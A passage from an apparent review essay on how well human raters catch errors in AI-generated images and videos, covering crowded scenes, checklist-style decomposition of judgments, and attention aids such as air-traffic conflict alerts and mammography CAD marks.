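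Their study also suggests that extra entities can help viewers spot fakes. Four students looked through 2,000 deepfake videos and images with several faces and noted what gave the fakes away. In 31.5% of cases it was a mismatch between faces, such as different lighting or sharpness, which can't appear in a picture of one person. Viewers can compare a fake face with a real one nearby. In a fully generated video, however, all the faces come from the same generator and may match.

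People don't notice each error independently. Someone who barely glances at a picture will miss most of its errors, and someone who studies it will find several. In the extreme case, if a picture has five errors, each with a 30% chance of being noticed, and a person notices either all of them or none, the chance of noticing at least one is still 30%. Extra errors also help viewers little if they are all subtle. One picture in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues had a malformed hand, an oddly shaped table, strange wall panels and an unnaturally soft face, yet participants identified it as AI-generated in only 38% of their answers.

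There is more direct evidence that several errors are easier to detect than one. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) describes an experiment in which people compared two displays of coloured dots. The total number of dots stayed the same, but the number that changed colour varied. People were better at detecting a change when more dots changed colour.

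### More detail in the prompt

In *Human vs. AI*, Moeßner and Adel (2025) tested whether more detailed prompts make AI images easier to recognise as AI-generated. Short prompts had three words, such as "photo of sandwich", and long ones were full captions of about ten words. Each of 200 participants judged 20 images from short prompts, 20 from long prompts and 20 photographs. They recognised 74% of the short-prompt images and 85% of the long-prompt images, and felt more certain about the long-prompt ones.

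The two researchers had predicted this result, because a detailed request forces the generator further from its training data and should cause more errors. But they did not count errors or entities. If people noticed each error equally often in both groups of images, the images from long prompts would need about 40% more errors to explain the difference. If those images had twice as many errors, people could have done better at the task even while noticing each error less often, for instance 61% of the time for each of two errors, compared with 74% for a single error.

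Crowded scenes should also cause more false alarms if people reject a picture as soon as one detail looks suspicious. Suppose each correct entity has a 5% chance of looking wrong. A photograph with two entities would then look wrong about 10% of the time, and one with ten entities about 40% of the time. But in Kamali and colleagues' experiment, people were slightly less likely to mistake photographs of groups for AI images than photographs of one face. One reason may be that people judge photographs as a whole. Participants in Moeßner and Adel's study said they had relied on their general impression for 65% of photographs. But for most of the photographs they wrongly called AI-generated, they pointed to a specific area.

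Scenes without people seem to be harder to judge. In *Real or Not Quiz*, an online game, more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 pictures and got 62% right. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) reports that players did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. The experiment that found portraits hardest compared only pictures of people, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A street can contain far more objects than a portrait, but few viewers know exactly how its windows and lamp posts should look, while everyone knows how many fingers a hand has. The number of entities may therefore matter less than how well people know what each should look like.

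### Time to look

Kamali and colleagues' website showed each picture after the first five for a randomly chosen time. People recognised 72% of AI images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after 20. Their accuracy on photographs rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds and then stayed about the same, so more time after that helped people only to find errors in AI images.

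Longer viewing helped with some pictures much more than others. The researchers give three examples, two of which show several people. Recognition of those two rose from 44% to 82% and from 27% to 70% when viewing time increased from one second to 20. But the researchers picked these examples because a closer look helped, and the averages combine all types of scene, so it is unclear whether pictures of groups generally need more time than portraits.

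Extra time helped most with what Kamali and colleagues call functional errors, or faults in how objects are made, placed or used. These include faulty interactions, such as a backpack strap that merges into a jacket or a sandwich held in an unlikely way, but also slack guitar strings and garbled writing. When people had unlimited time instead of one second, their accuracy improved by 18% on images with functional errors and by 11% on images with errors in people's bodies. Functional errors often appear away from the main subject, so people may need a few seconds to find them.

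People seldom mentioned functional errors, even though these were common. The researchers found functional errors in 58.7% of the 218 AI images that people recognised as AI-generated less than 80% of the time, and anatomical errors in 51.4%. But when participants explained why they thought a picture was AI-generated, only 21% of their comments mentioned functional errors, while 61% mentioned anatomy. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the comments also covered easier pictures and an AI model sorted the comments into categories. Participants also needed only one reason, so someone who noticed a sixth finger could answer without checking the rest of the scene. The comments therefore show which errors people relied on, but not how many others they would have found if asked to keep looking.

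### Videos

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips. Half the clips were real and half came from Veo 3.1, and none showed identifiable people. Participants first watched 20 clips to describe them, then judged whether 20 others were AI-generated. They were right 66.4% of the time on average.

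In one AI-generated clip of three balls, an orange ball rolls quickly from left to right while a tennis ball slowly changes from green to brown. Participants who thought the clip was real had looked more at other parts of the picture than those who recognised it as AI-generated. This would be expected if the rolling ball drew their attention away from the colour change. However, the comparison comes from a single clip, and some participants may have kept looking at the tennis ball because they had already noticed its colour changing.

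The task also changed where people looked. In another clip, a balloon bursts while a stick on the apparatus next to it turns into two. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon and its remains, while those looking for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the stick. A rater judging whether a kitchen video matches its prompt may likewise watch the main action and miss errors elsewhere that they would find if told to look for them.

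In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated clips of about 8 to 12 seconds, without sound. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked, but still got only 60% right. They recognised 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those made from a text prompt alone. They also mistook about half of the real clips of natural environments for AI. The experiment varied the subject and the way the clips were made, so it can't show whether adding entities would have made replay more or less useful.

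More recent studies have found similar accuracy. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers recognised generated videos in 60.3% of 48,114 judgments and mistook real videos for generated ones in 22.8% of cases. Expertise did not help in *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), where 212 undergraduates got 55% of answers right and 13 AI specialists got 52% right on the same 22 clips. In a pilot for *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), accuracy averaged 60% over the 42 selected videos but ranged from 25% to 88% for individual videos. That range is far wider than the five-point gap between the easiest and hardest types of scene in the experiment with still pictures, so a difference in accuracy between a few sparse videos and a few crowded ones could easily reflect which videos the researchers chose.

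Datasets of ratings can avoid the difficulty of judging crowded scenes. *MotionInsight* told raters which moving object to judge in each clip and favoured source videos in which one object dominated the motion. The good agreement between its raters may not carry over to a kitchen scene where they have to decide which of ten entities to watch.

### Seeing an error without recognising it

People can look at an error in a picture and still fail to detect it. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) showed 59 people photographs that were either unedited or contained a single edit, and asked them whether AI had modified each one. Webcams recorded where they looked. Each edit replaced an object with something plausible or implausible and covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the picture. In one photograph, a dog became either a cat or a toaster of the same size.

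Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of 1,704 trials with edited pictures (81%) but answered correctly in only 841 (49%). So in at least 540 trials, they looked at the edit and still missed it. They spent more total time looking at large edits, but size had no reliable effect on accuracy once Deng corrected for the number of statistical tests. They didn't look at implausible edits any more than plausible ones, but implausibility roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

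These results suggest that a rater can miss an error in a crowded scene in two ways. The rater may never look at it, which should become more likely as entities are added because there are more places to look. Or the rater may look straight at it and see nothing wrong. A green shirt looks plausible to a rater who has forgotten that it was blue, while a cup halfway through a palm looks wrong without any memory of earlier frames. Extra entities might therefore make both errors harder to find but only the colour change harder to recognise. The study can't test this because it did not vary the number of objects, and webcams measure gaze only roughly.

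### Disagreement about crowded pictures

Annotators who draw boxes around objects provide another kind of evidence. If one annotator marks an object and another does not, the object is unmatched. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, studied how the number of unmatched objects depends on how many an annotator marks in a picture. For n marked objects, their model predicts:

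expected number unmatched = exp(a + b × n)

The slope, b, was 0.256 for chest X-rays marked by radiologists and 0.021 for photographs of everyday scenes. Each additional object therefore raises the expected number of unmatched objects by 29% in X-rays and 2% in everyday scenes. Ten more objects multiply that number by 13 in X-rays and 1.2 in everyday scenes.

A picture with more objects would have more unmatched ones even if annotators were equally careful with each, so the share of objects they disagree about matters more than the number. In this model, that share falls until n reaches 1/b, which is about four objects for X-rays and 48 for everyday scenes, and then rises. But these turning points depend on the exponential curve that the researchers chose.

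The steep slope for X-rays could have causes other than crowding. A radiologist who marks every faint shadow will have both more marks and more unmatched ones than a cautious colleague looking at the same X-ray. Two boxes also counted as a match only if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered, so radiologists who found the same shadow but drew its edges differently could count as disagreeing. The results measure disagreement rather than missed errors, because nobody knew which marks were correct.

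Object size may also explain part of the pattern. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst found that unmatched objects were systematically smaller than matched ones, and objects tend to be smaller in crowded pictures. Still, the contrast between the two types of picture is consistent with people's trouble with landscapes. Both suggest that extra entities harm judgment less when everyone knows what they should look like, as with cups and chairs, than when even experts disagree about what counts as an entity.

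### A test with planted errors

No published experiment seems to have inserted one error of fixed size into an AI output and varied only the number of entities around it, though such a test would not be hard to set up. Deng controlled the size of the edit but not the number of objects. Nightingale and colleagues compared photographs containing one kind of edit with photographs containing four kinds at once, so they varied the number of errors rather than the number of entities.

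The experimenters should build the kitchen in animation software, because a video generator would add errors of its own. They can then add cooks and objects around the cup that passes through a hand without changing anything else. Besides comparing two, five and ten entities, they could include a few further conditions to help explain any fall in the hit rate:

| Condition | What it would help to explain |
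|---|---|
| New entities stay far from the cup | Whether number matters without crowding |
| The same entities stand close to the cup | How much crowding adds |
| Steam and patterned walls replace the new entities | Whether visual noise is enough |
| A cook has six fingers, and the cup is normal | Whether errors within one entity suffer less |

The added cooks must not hide the error. To check this, a separate group could watch every version with an arrow pointing at the cup. If they catch the error about 95% of the time in all versions, it is equally visible in each, and any drop in detection without the arrow comes from having to search for the error. If they catch it less often in the crowded version, the added cooks have made the error itself harder to see.

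Editing software can also leave traces that help people spot an error. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged photographs in which AI had redrawn one region. They recognised 63.8% of the edited pictures when the software had also slightly altered the rest of the image, but only 56.2% when the researchers restored the original background. The traces seem to help even though most people would not consciously notice them. Rendering the faulty and correct versions in the same way avoids this problem.

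Experiments need a correct version of every faulty clip to measure false alarms, and each rater should see only one of the two. Without the correct clips, raters who had only become more reluctant to report errors would seem to have become worse at detecting them. The share of faulty clips should also be the same at every level of crowding, or raters may learn to expect errors in crowded scenes.

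Raters should say what is wrong and where. Otherwise, a rater who wrongly objects to a pan would get credit for detecting an error that is actually in a cup. Nightingale and colleagues asked people first whether a photograph had been altered and then which of nine boxes contained the change. The edits covered two boxes on average, so a random click would be right at least 22% of the time. A written description together with a click on the exact spot and moment would be much harder to get right by chance.

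Some raters should see each clip once, while others replay it for as long as they like and have their time recorded. If the hit rate falls with crowding only after a single viewing, crowded scenes mostly take longer to judge. If it also falls with free replay, raters are stopping too soon or failing to recognise what they see.

The number of judgments needed depends on the size of the drop. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of faulty clips that raters must judge at each level is roughly:

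N = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. A drop from 80% to 60% gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.04, or about 80 judgments per level, plus about as many judgments of correct clips. This assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. If each rater contributes m judgments, and answers from the same rater have correlation r, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, this gives about 150 judgments from 15 raters at each level. Having the same raters judge all levels would reduce the number, because differences between people would matter less.

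The experimenters also need many different kitchens, each in a sparse and a crowded version, because a result from one kitchen might depend on its layout. Detecting a smaller drop, such as from 80% to 75%, takes far more data, about 1,090 judgments per level even if each comes from a different person. An experiment with 80 judgments per level could therefore detect a sudden, large drop between five and ten entities but would probably miss a gradual decline of a few points with each added cook.

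## Splitting a judgment into smaller questions

Decomposition replaces one overall judgment of a scene with a series of smaller questions, which raters may still be able to answer when they can't judge a crowded scene all at once. There is reason to expect it to help. In the flicker task, people found a change much faster when they knew which object would change, and radiologists missed fewer lesions when they knew which type to look for. A question such as "Does the cup pass through a hand?" likewise tells a rater where to look. Studies of rating forms show that smaller questions often make raters agree more, but none of these studies planted errors to test whether raters also catch more of them.

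### From a description to a list of questions

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure that several later studies adopted. It breaks the prompt into atoms, the smallest claims that someone can check separately. An atom can be an entity (there is a cup), an attribute (the cup is white), a relation between two entities (the cook holds the cup) or a feature of the whole picture, such as bright lighting. Each atom becomes one yes/no question. "Is there a white cup?" covers two atoms, so a "no" could mean that the cup is the wrong colour or that there is no cup. The questions should also cover everything in the prompt, add nothing to it and not repeat each other.

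Some questions make sense only if the answer to another question is "yes". Cho and colleagues noticed that AI models often answered that a picture contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. They therefore link each question to those it depends on, and skip it if the answer to any of those is "no". A language model writes the atoms, the questions and the links in three separate steps. Experts checked the results for 30 prompts against a list of atoms that people had written. They found that 92.2% of the questions matched an atom on the list, and every atom on the list had a question.

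Suppose the prompt for part of the kitchen video is "A cook hands a white cup to another cook". A list of questions could look like this:

| No. | Question | Ask only after "yes" to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a cook? | – |
| 2 | Is there a second cook? | – |
| 3 | Is there a cup? | – |
| 4 | Is the cup white? | 3 |
| 5 | Does the first cook hold the cup at the start? | 1, 3 |
| 6 | Does the second cook hold the cup at the end? | 2, 3 |
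| 7 | Does the first cook's hand stay outside the cup? | 5 |
| 8 | Does the second cook's hand stay outside the cup? | 6 |
| 9 | Does the first cook let go only after the second has a grip? | 5, 6 |

The hand-over involves three entities, so a single relation between two can't describe it, and questions 5, 6 and 9 cover it together. The prompt doesn't mention what questions 7 to 9 ask about, because people take it for granted that hands don't pass through cups. Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) added questions of this kind in *Physics Question Scene Graph* to adapt the method to video. In their version, questions about physics mostly depend on questions about actions, which depend on questions about objects.

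*DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses two rules to turn the answers into a score. The first takes the share of correct answers, and the second passes an image only if every answer is correct. If the second cook's hand passes through the cup, the video gets 8 out of 9 (89%) under the first rule and fails under the second. If there is no cup, the answer to question 3 is "no" and questions 4 to 9 no longer apply. Pothiraj and colleagues count such questions as "no", which gives 2 out of 9 (22%). Leaving them out would give 2 out of 3 (67%). The share of correct answers is useful for comparing video generators, but one serious error in a long list hardly changes it.

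### Marking errors instead of scoring the picture

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) compared rating forms with the same raters. Six professional annotators judged pictures made by three image generators from 30 prompts per skill. For visible faults, or artifacts, the annotators either scored the whole picture from 1 to 5 or brushed over the faulty areas. For writing inside a picture, they used three forms.

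| What they judged | Rating form | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Artifacts | Marking faulty areas | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Writing | Yes or no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Writing | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Writing | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.82 is large, but it is a rise in agreement, not necessarily in accuracy, since all six annotators could miss the same fault. Alpha also compares only how much of the picture each annotator marked, not where. If one annotator marks 2% of the picture on a hand and another marks 2% on a pan, they count as agreeing. Maps of the marks show that annotators chose the same places when a fault was obvious but differed over things like reflections.

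Eldesokey and colleagues also report that extreme disagreement fell from 62.2% of pictures to none, but this is less impressive than it seems because of how they defined "extreme". Two annotators had to differ by at least 40% of the scale, which for marks means 40% of the picture's area. In their later test of four generators, the artifact scores were all between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1, which suggests that annotators typically marked less than 1% of a picture and so could hardly have differed by 40%.

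For writing, annotators judged each expected word and marked any gap that contained an extra word. The score is correct words minus faulty gaps, divided by the number of expected words, with a minimum of zero. If a sign on the kitchen door should read "STAFF ONLY BEYOND THIS POINT" but reads "STAFF ONLY ONLY BEYOND THIS PIONT", it has four correct words and one faulty gap, so it scores (4 − 1)/5 = 60%. With a yes/no question, it would count as wrong. Much of the gain in agreement may come from this partial credit rather than from the splitting, since a score from 1 to 5 already raised alpha to 0.81, and its confidence interval overlaps with the one for word-by-word judgments.

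Sometimes raters need information more than they need smaller questions. When the annotators had to recognise landmarks, artistic styles or named characters, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With reference images next to the picture, this fell to 2.5%, and alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57. A short clip of a real hand-over might help raters similarly, though this study used only still pictures.

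### Checklists, questions and overall choices

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators per picture whether the picture matched its whole prompt. The prompts came from an older test, GenEval, and involved at most two kinds of object. All three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures. For their new test, which has longer prompts, the researchers replaced the single question with a checklist of atoms. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. In a 200-item pilot, all three annotators agreed 91% of the time.

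Higher agreement on harder prompts suggests that the checklist helped, but the comparison was not controlled, because the prompts changed along with the form. The 91% could also refer to either completed checklists or single ticks. If it refers to single ticks, and disagreements are independent, three annotators would agree on an entire six-atom checklist only 57% of the time (0.91⁶).

A single question worked less well for Sun and colleagues. Three of the researchers looked at pairs of pictures for 200 prompts and chose the one that matched the prompt better, or called it a tie. All three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts, and their votes split almost evenly between the two generators (50.08 to 49.92). In a second study, outside raters answered about eight small questions about each picture. Agreement was 0.684, on a measure that the paper does not name, and one generator got 74.3% correct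 answers against the other's 70.9%. The gap between the generators was clearer with the small questions, but the second study also used 1,060 prompts, so its size may explain part of this.

The fairest comparison comes from Google DeepMind. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 ratings of pictures from four generators, using four rating forms for the same prompts. Raters gave an overall score, marked which words of the prompt the picture got right, answered questions from a graph, or chose the better of two pictures. These are the average alphas:

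| Rating form | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts written to test specific skills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Questions from a graph | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Choice between two pictures | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Raters agreed clearly more on questions from a graph than on overall scores for prompts that tested specific skills, but barely more for prompts from existing datasets. In the second group, they agreed more on overall scores for two of the four generators. Splitting therefore doesn't reliably improve agreement. Raters agreed least when choosing between two pictures, although developers often use such choices to train reward models. One reason may be that when two pictures are about equally good, the choice between them is nearly random.

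The choice of form also affected which generator came last. With prompts from existing datasets, Google's Imagen had the lowest overall scores, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worst on the questions. Results from the three forms in which raters judge one picture at a time were only about 70% accurate at predicting which of two pictures raters would choose.

### How small error rates compound

An output can get nearly every atom right and still be wrong as a whole. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of complete prompts, as judged by people. As with noticing every error in a picture, the chance of getting all n atoms right is p^n if each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The table compares this formula with the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which got 84.4% of atoms right:

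| Atoms in the prompt | All right if each is right 98% of the time | All right if each is right 84.4% of the time | Actual result for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 60% | 58% |
| 5 | 90% | 43% | 42% |
| 7 | 87% | 31% | 18% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 4% |

The formula works well for short prompts but greatly overestimates success on long ones. Each level has only about 50 pictures, so the 4% represents two of them, but the gap is too large to be chance. Longer prompts seem to make each atom harder to get right. Gemini drew 99% of the objects correctly but only about 70% of the counts and positions, and longer prompts have room for more counts and positions. Much the same is probably true of a busy kitchen, where the extra questions would mostly be about how cooks and objects relate.

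Raters' own mistakes compound in the same way. A rater who answers each question correctly 98% of the time will complete a list of ten questions without a mistake 82% of the time, and a list of 40 questions 45% of the time.

### Questions about physics

Raters find it harder to agree about physics than about what a video contains. Pothiraj and colleagues had three people score each of 50 generated videos from 1 to 5. Agreement (alpha) was 0.64 for actions, 0.59 for objects and 0.54 for physics. Raters disagreed most when a video clearly broke physical laws, presumably because they differed on how much to lower the score. They gave overall scores rather than answering smaller questions, so these results don't show whether splitting a judgment helps.

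In one test of splitting, people answered 444 questions about 30 videos. The share of "yes" answers correlated at 0.80 with people's overall scores for the same videos. The correlation fell to 0.75 when the researchers ignored the links between questions, and to 0.68 when they replaced the questions with one score each for objects, actions and physics. These drops favour using small questions and keeping the links between them. But with only 30 videos, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.90, so chance may explain the differences. The overall scores also can't show whether splitting raises the hit rate, because raters may overlook the same error both times.

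Long lists of questions would cost less to answer if AI models could do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the same answer as people to 88.4% of the questions about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics, and it tended to say "yes" too often. The AI judge that Kamath and colleagues used was instead too harsh on actions such as chasing or jumping over something, giving four leading generators an average score of 31.4 for these when people gave them 65.0. Newer models may do better, but in both studies the AI judges had far more trouble with interactions than with objects, and interactions are where raters of crowded scenes need the most help.

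### Seeing the parts but not the whole

In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what people gain and lose when they look at an output in pieces. Ten people who work with language models reviewed horror stories and advertisements that one AI model had written and another had evaluated. In one task, the evaluation gave separate verdicts on short fragments of each text, and in the other, it gave each text a single score and explanation. The participants looked for problems in both the evaluations and the texts.

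Participants found an average of 3.4 problems in the evaluations when they had fragments, compared with 2.3 when each text had a single score. They found fewer problems in the texts themselves with fragments (2.7 against 3.6), although this difference could be due to chance. The workload felt about the same. Participants opened complete texts less often when they had fragments, about 21 times instead of 34, and some said they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as a story's structure and coherence.

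Only ten people took part, and a text is easier to divide than a video because its sentences come one after another. Still, the results suggest that splitting may help people check an AI judge's verdicts without helping them find more errors in the output. A rater who checks a list of answers about each cook might notice a wrong answer but miss that two cooks have swapped places.

### Errors nobody wrote a question for

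If a ladle floats behind the cooks but the prompt doesn't mention a ladle, no question will cover it. Pothiraj and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cover only interactions that follow from the prompt. For 20 prompts, AI models reproduced at least 95% of the questions that people had written, but the ones they missed included questions about how objects other than the main subject affect one another. Such interactions become more common as scenes get more crowded.

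A list of 40 questions about hands and cups could even make the ladle harder to notice, much as counting passes made viewers more likely to miss the gorilla.

Wiles and colleagues reduce omissions by having a language model label every part of the prompt that refers to something visible, then write a question for each label. This helps the model remember the cup's colour but does nothing about the ladle. Letting raters mark anything that looks wrong is a better remedy, since marking doesn't depend on a list. But raters can't mark something that isn't there, and Eldesokey and colleagues name missing objects and body parts as a weakness of their method. Questions work well for these, because the answer to "Are there six cooks?" is "no" when one is missing. Using both methods would therefore cover more errors than either alone.

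Raters also need to look at the scene as a whole. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with the fragments and then moving to the complete output, but they did not compare this with the reverse order. The reverse may be better for catching unexpected errors, because a rater who watches the kitchen once before reading any questions is not yet concentrating on particular hands.

### Errors that exist only between parts

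A rater can answer every small question correctly and still pass a faulty video. In the earlier chain of collisions, a rater may correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the cup, the pan and the plate each move believably, even though the plate ends up moving far too fast for the nudge that set off the chain.

Judging parts separately can also produce false alarms. When someone asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the AI evaluator in the study by Kim and colleagues flagged several sentences of the answer as harmful. Those sentences looked dangerous on their own but were harmless as advice about balloons.

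Errors that involve several parts need questions that span those parts, such as "Could that nudge have thrown the plate so far?" or "Is the cook who arrives at the sink the one who left the stove?" With these questions, the rater knows what to compare but still has to compare it from memory. Splitting reduces the load on the rater only when the error lies within one part.

### Too many pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entities, so asking one question about each pair takes 45 questions for 10 entities and 190 for 20. If a rater rewatches a ten-second clip for each question, rating a clip with 20 entities takes more than half an hour.

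Raters can avoid much of this work by answering each question before the ones that depend on it. Suppose they must judge whether two entities touch and, if so, whether the grip and timing are right and whether one entity passes through the other. Asking all four questions about each of 45 pairs would require 180 answers. If only six pairs touch, and raters answer the last three questions only for those pairs, the total falls to 45 + 6 × 3 = 63.

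Software that tracks the entities could also remove pairs that never come close to each other on the screen. This would miss a cup that rises from the worktop with nobody near it, because the error is the lack of contact. Asking "Does something make it move?" about each object would cover this case with only one extra question per object.

### False alarms that add up

False alarms add up over questions just as they do over entities. If a rater wrongly answers "no" to 3% of questions about correct items, independently each time, they will flag 26% of correct scenes with a list of ten questions, 70% with 40 questions (1 − 0.97^40), and 85% with the 63 questions about the kitchen. Even at 1%, they will flag a third of correct scenes with 40 questions. If any "no" fails the video, crowded videos will fail more often than sparse ones because they need more questions, whether or not they contain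 more errors.

Scoring the share of correct answers avoids this, because one false alarm among 40 questions lowers the score by only 2.5 percentage points, but a real error lowers it by the same small amount. A second rater is a better safeguard and would have little to recheck, since a correct scene with 40 questions gets 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 false alarms on average. If a "no" counts only when both raters give it, and their mistakes are independent, the share of correct scenes that they flag falls from 70% to about 3.5%.

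This also lowers the hit rate. If each rater independently catches 80% of errors, both will catch 64% of them. The second rater should do better than 80%, though, because the question now points to a specific problem. The raters may also make the same mistakes. For example, steam that makes a cup seem to merge with a hand can fool both of them.

Badly written questions cause false alarms, and adding more raters doesn't remove them. One prompt in the study by Wiles and colleagues was for a scene without cars, but the generated question was whether there were cars. Raters who judged the prompt word by word gave all four pictures full marks, while the pictures scored only 50% to 67% on the generated questions. The researchers then added a filter that compares each question and its expected answer with the original prompt, and removes questions that don't follow from it. When an AI model answered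 the remaining questions, the correlation with people's overall scores rose from 0.42 to 0.51 for prompts from existing datasets. The filter helped more than the earlier step of making the questions cover the whole prompt, which raised the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.34.

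## Highlights, alerts and other attention aids

With a list of questions, a rater knows what to check but still has to find the right place and moment in the video. Attention aids help with that search. Slow motion and replay give raters more looks at a scene. Other aids hide part of it, for instance by fading out everyone except two cooks. Highlights and alerts point to a place, and a machine critique describes a suspected error in words, such as "the cup passes through the cook's thumb after four seconds". Air traffic controllers and radiologists have used such aids for decades. The main risk in both jobs is that people come to rely on the aids and miss what the aids don't mark.

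### Showing less of the scene

In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, a NASA study by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, eight retired controllers managed a simulated sector for an hour at a time. In some runs, the radar screen stayed blank until software predicted a conflict. All the traffic then appeared, with the two aircraft in conflict highlighted, and the controller had to keep them apart. In other runs, the same controllers watched the full screen and found the conflicts themselves.

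With the blank screen, controllers rated their workload at 1.7 instead of 2.5 on a six-point scale when traffic peaked at 18 aircraft, and at 2.1 instead of 3.1 when it peaked at 22. They took about a second longer to answer questions about the traffic but got about as many right. They resolved conflicts in 45 seconds on average, compared with 68 when they had found the conflict themselves, but this difference could be due to chance. In an earlier analysis that included shorter runs, the difference was in the opposite direction.

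The blank screen also hid information that controllers needed. After they turned an aircraft off course to avoid a conflict, the screen went blank again, and they couldn't see when to turn the aircraft back unless they switched the display on by hand. Similarly, a rater who sees only the hand and cup that software flagged could judge that grasp without distraction but couldn't notice a ladle floating behind the cooks. Showing one cook at a time would be worse, because judging a hand-over requires seeing both cooks and the cup.

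Grouping simplifies a scene without hiding anything, as the colours that showed altitude did in the experiments by Remington and colleagues. In the kitchen, software could outline each cook in a different colour. If two cooks swapped faces as they crossed paths, the rater could compare the face inside the red outline before and after, without remembering who went where. This would work only if the software tracked the cooks correctly.

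### Conflict alerts

Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) tested alerts that leave the whole scene in view in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*. Software predicted conflicts minutes ahead and showed them either on both the main radar display and a second display, normally used by an assistant, or on the second display alone. Eight controllers each completed twelve 50-minute runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The researchers had also planned to vary how reliable the alerts were, but a setup error kept the key settings the same in every run, so the study provides little evidence about how reliable an alert has to be.

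Controllers were too busy to use the alerts on the second display. When an alert appeared on the main display, they took an average of 25.6 seconds to correct an altitude instruction that had led to a conflict, compared with 62.6 seconds without an alert. This comparison is based on 22 cases, and some of those without an alert may have been less urgent.

The alerts may have slightly hurt the controllers' other work. Controllers switched 83% of departing aircraft to the next sector's radio frequency correctly and on time when the main display had no alerts, and 79% when it did. Observers also rated the controllers' awareness of the traffic lower when the display had alerts, and noticed a slight tendency to react to alerts instead of looking for conflicts. One controller steered an aircraft around restricted airspace and into the path of another. The controller said, "I completely forgot about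 it," and the software had given no early alert about the pair.

In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied cases in Swedish airspace in which aircraft came too close even though the detection tool worked as designed. They suggest that such lapses may occur partly because time spent examining the tool's alerts comes at the expense of controllers' own search. Inaccurate tools create a second problem. In simulations where aircraft largely kept themselves apart, a reliable aid improved experienced controllers' performance and reduced their workload, but when the aid was inaccurate, they detected a particular conflict better without it.

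The alerts that Willems and colleagues tested were also poorly suited to judging interactions because they showed how many conflicts an aircraft had but not which other aircraft were involved. One controller asked aloud, "Who are you coming together with?" Similarly, if a kitchen scene has ten entities and the cup has a box around it, the viewer still has nine possible partners to check. Drawing a line between the cup and a hand reduces that to one pair.

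### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as mammograms (breast X-rays), for a radiologist to inspect. In a British trial with 50 readers, the marks made no significant difference to the share of cancers that readers caught or to their false alarms. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed this up with a set of 60 cases in which the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers saw the marks, and 19 others judged the same mammograms without them. The table gives the results, along with d-prime values calculated from the group averages:

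| What the software marked | Hit rate with marks | Hit rate without | False alarm rate with marks | False alarm rate without | d-prime with marks | d-prime without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer | 81% | 90% | – | – | – | – |
| Only other places | 53% | 66% | 8% | 13% | 1.48 | 1.54 |
| Nothing | 21% | 46% | 6% | 12% | 0.75 | 1.07 |

The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the group using computer-aided detection (CAD) did worse even on cancers that the software had marked correctly. If that group's readers were simply weaker by 9 percentage points, CAD would still account for 16 of the 25 points lost on cancers in unmarked mammograms. Excluding six cancers that were probably impossible to see, readers with CAD caught 33% of the cancers in unmarked mammograms, and readers without it caught 54%.

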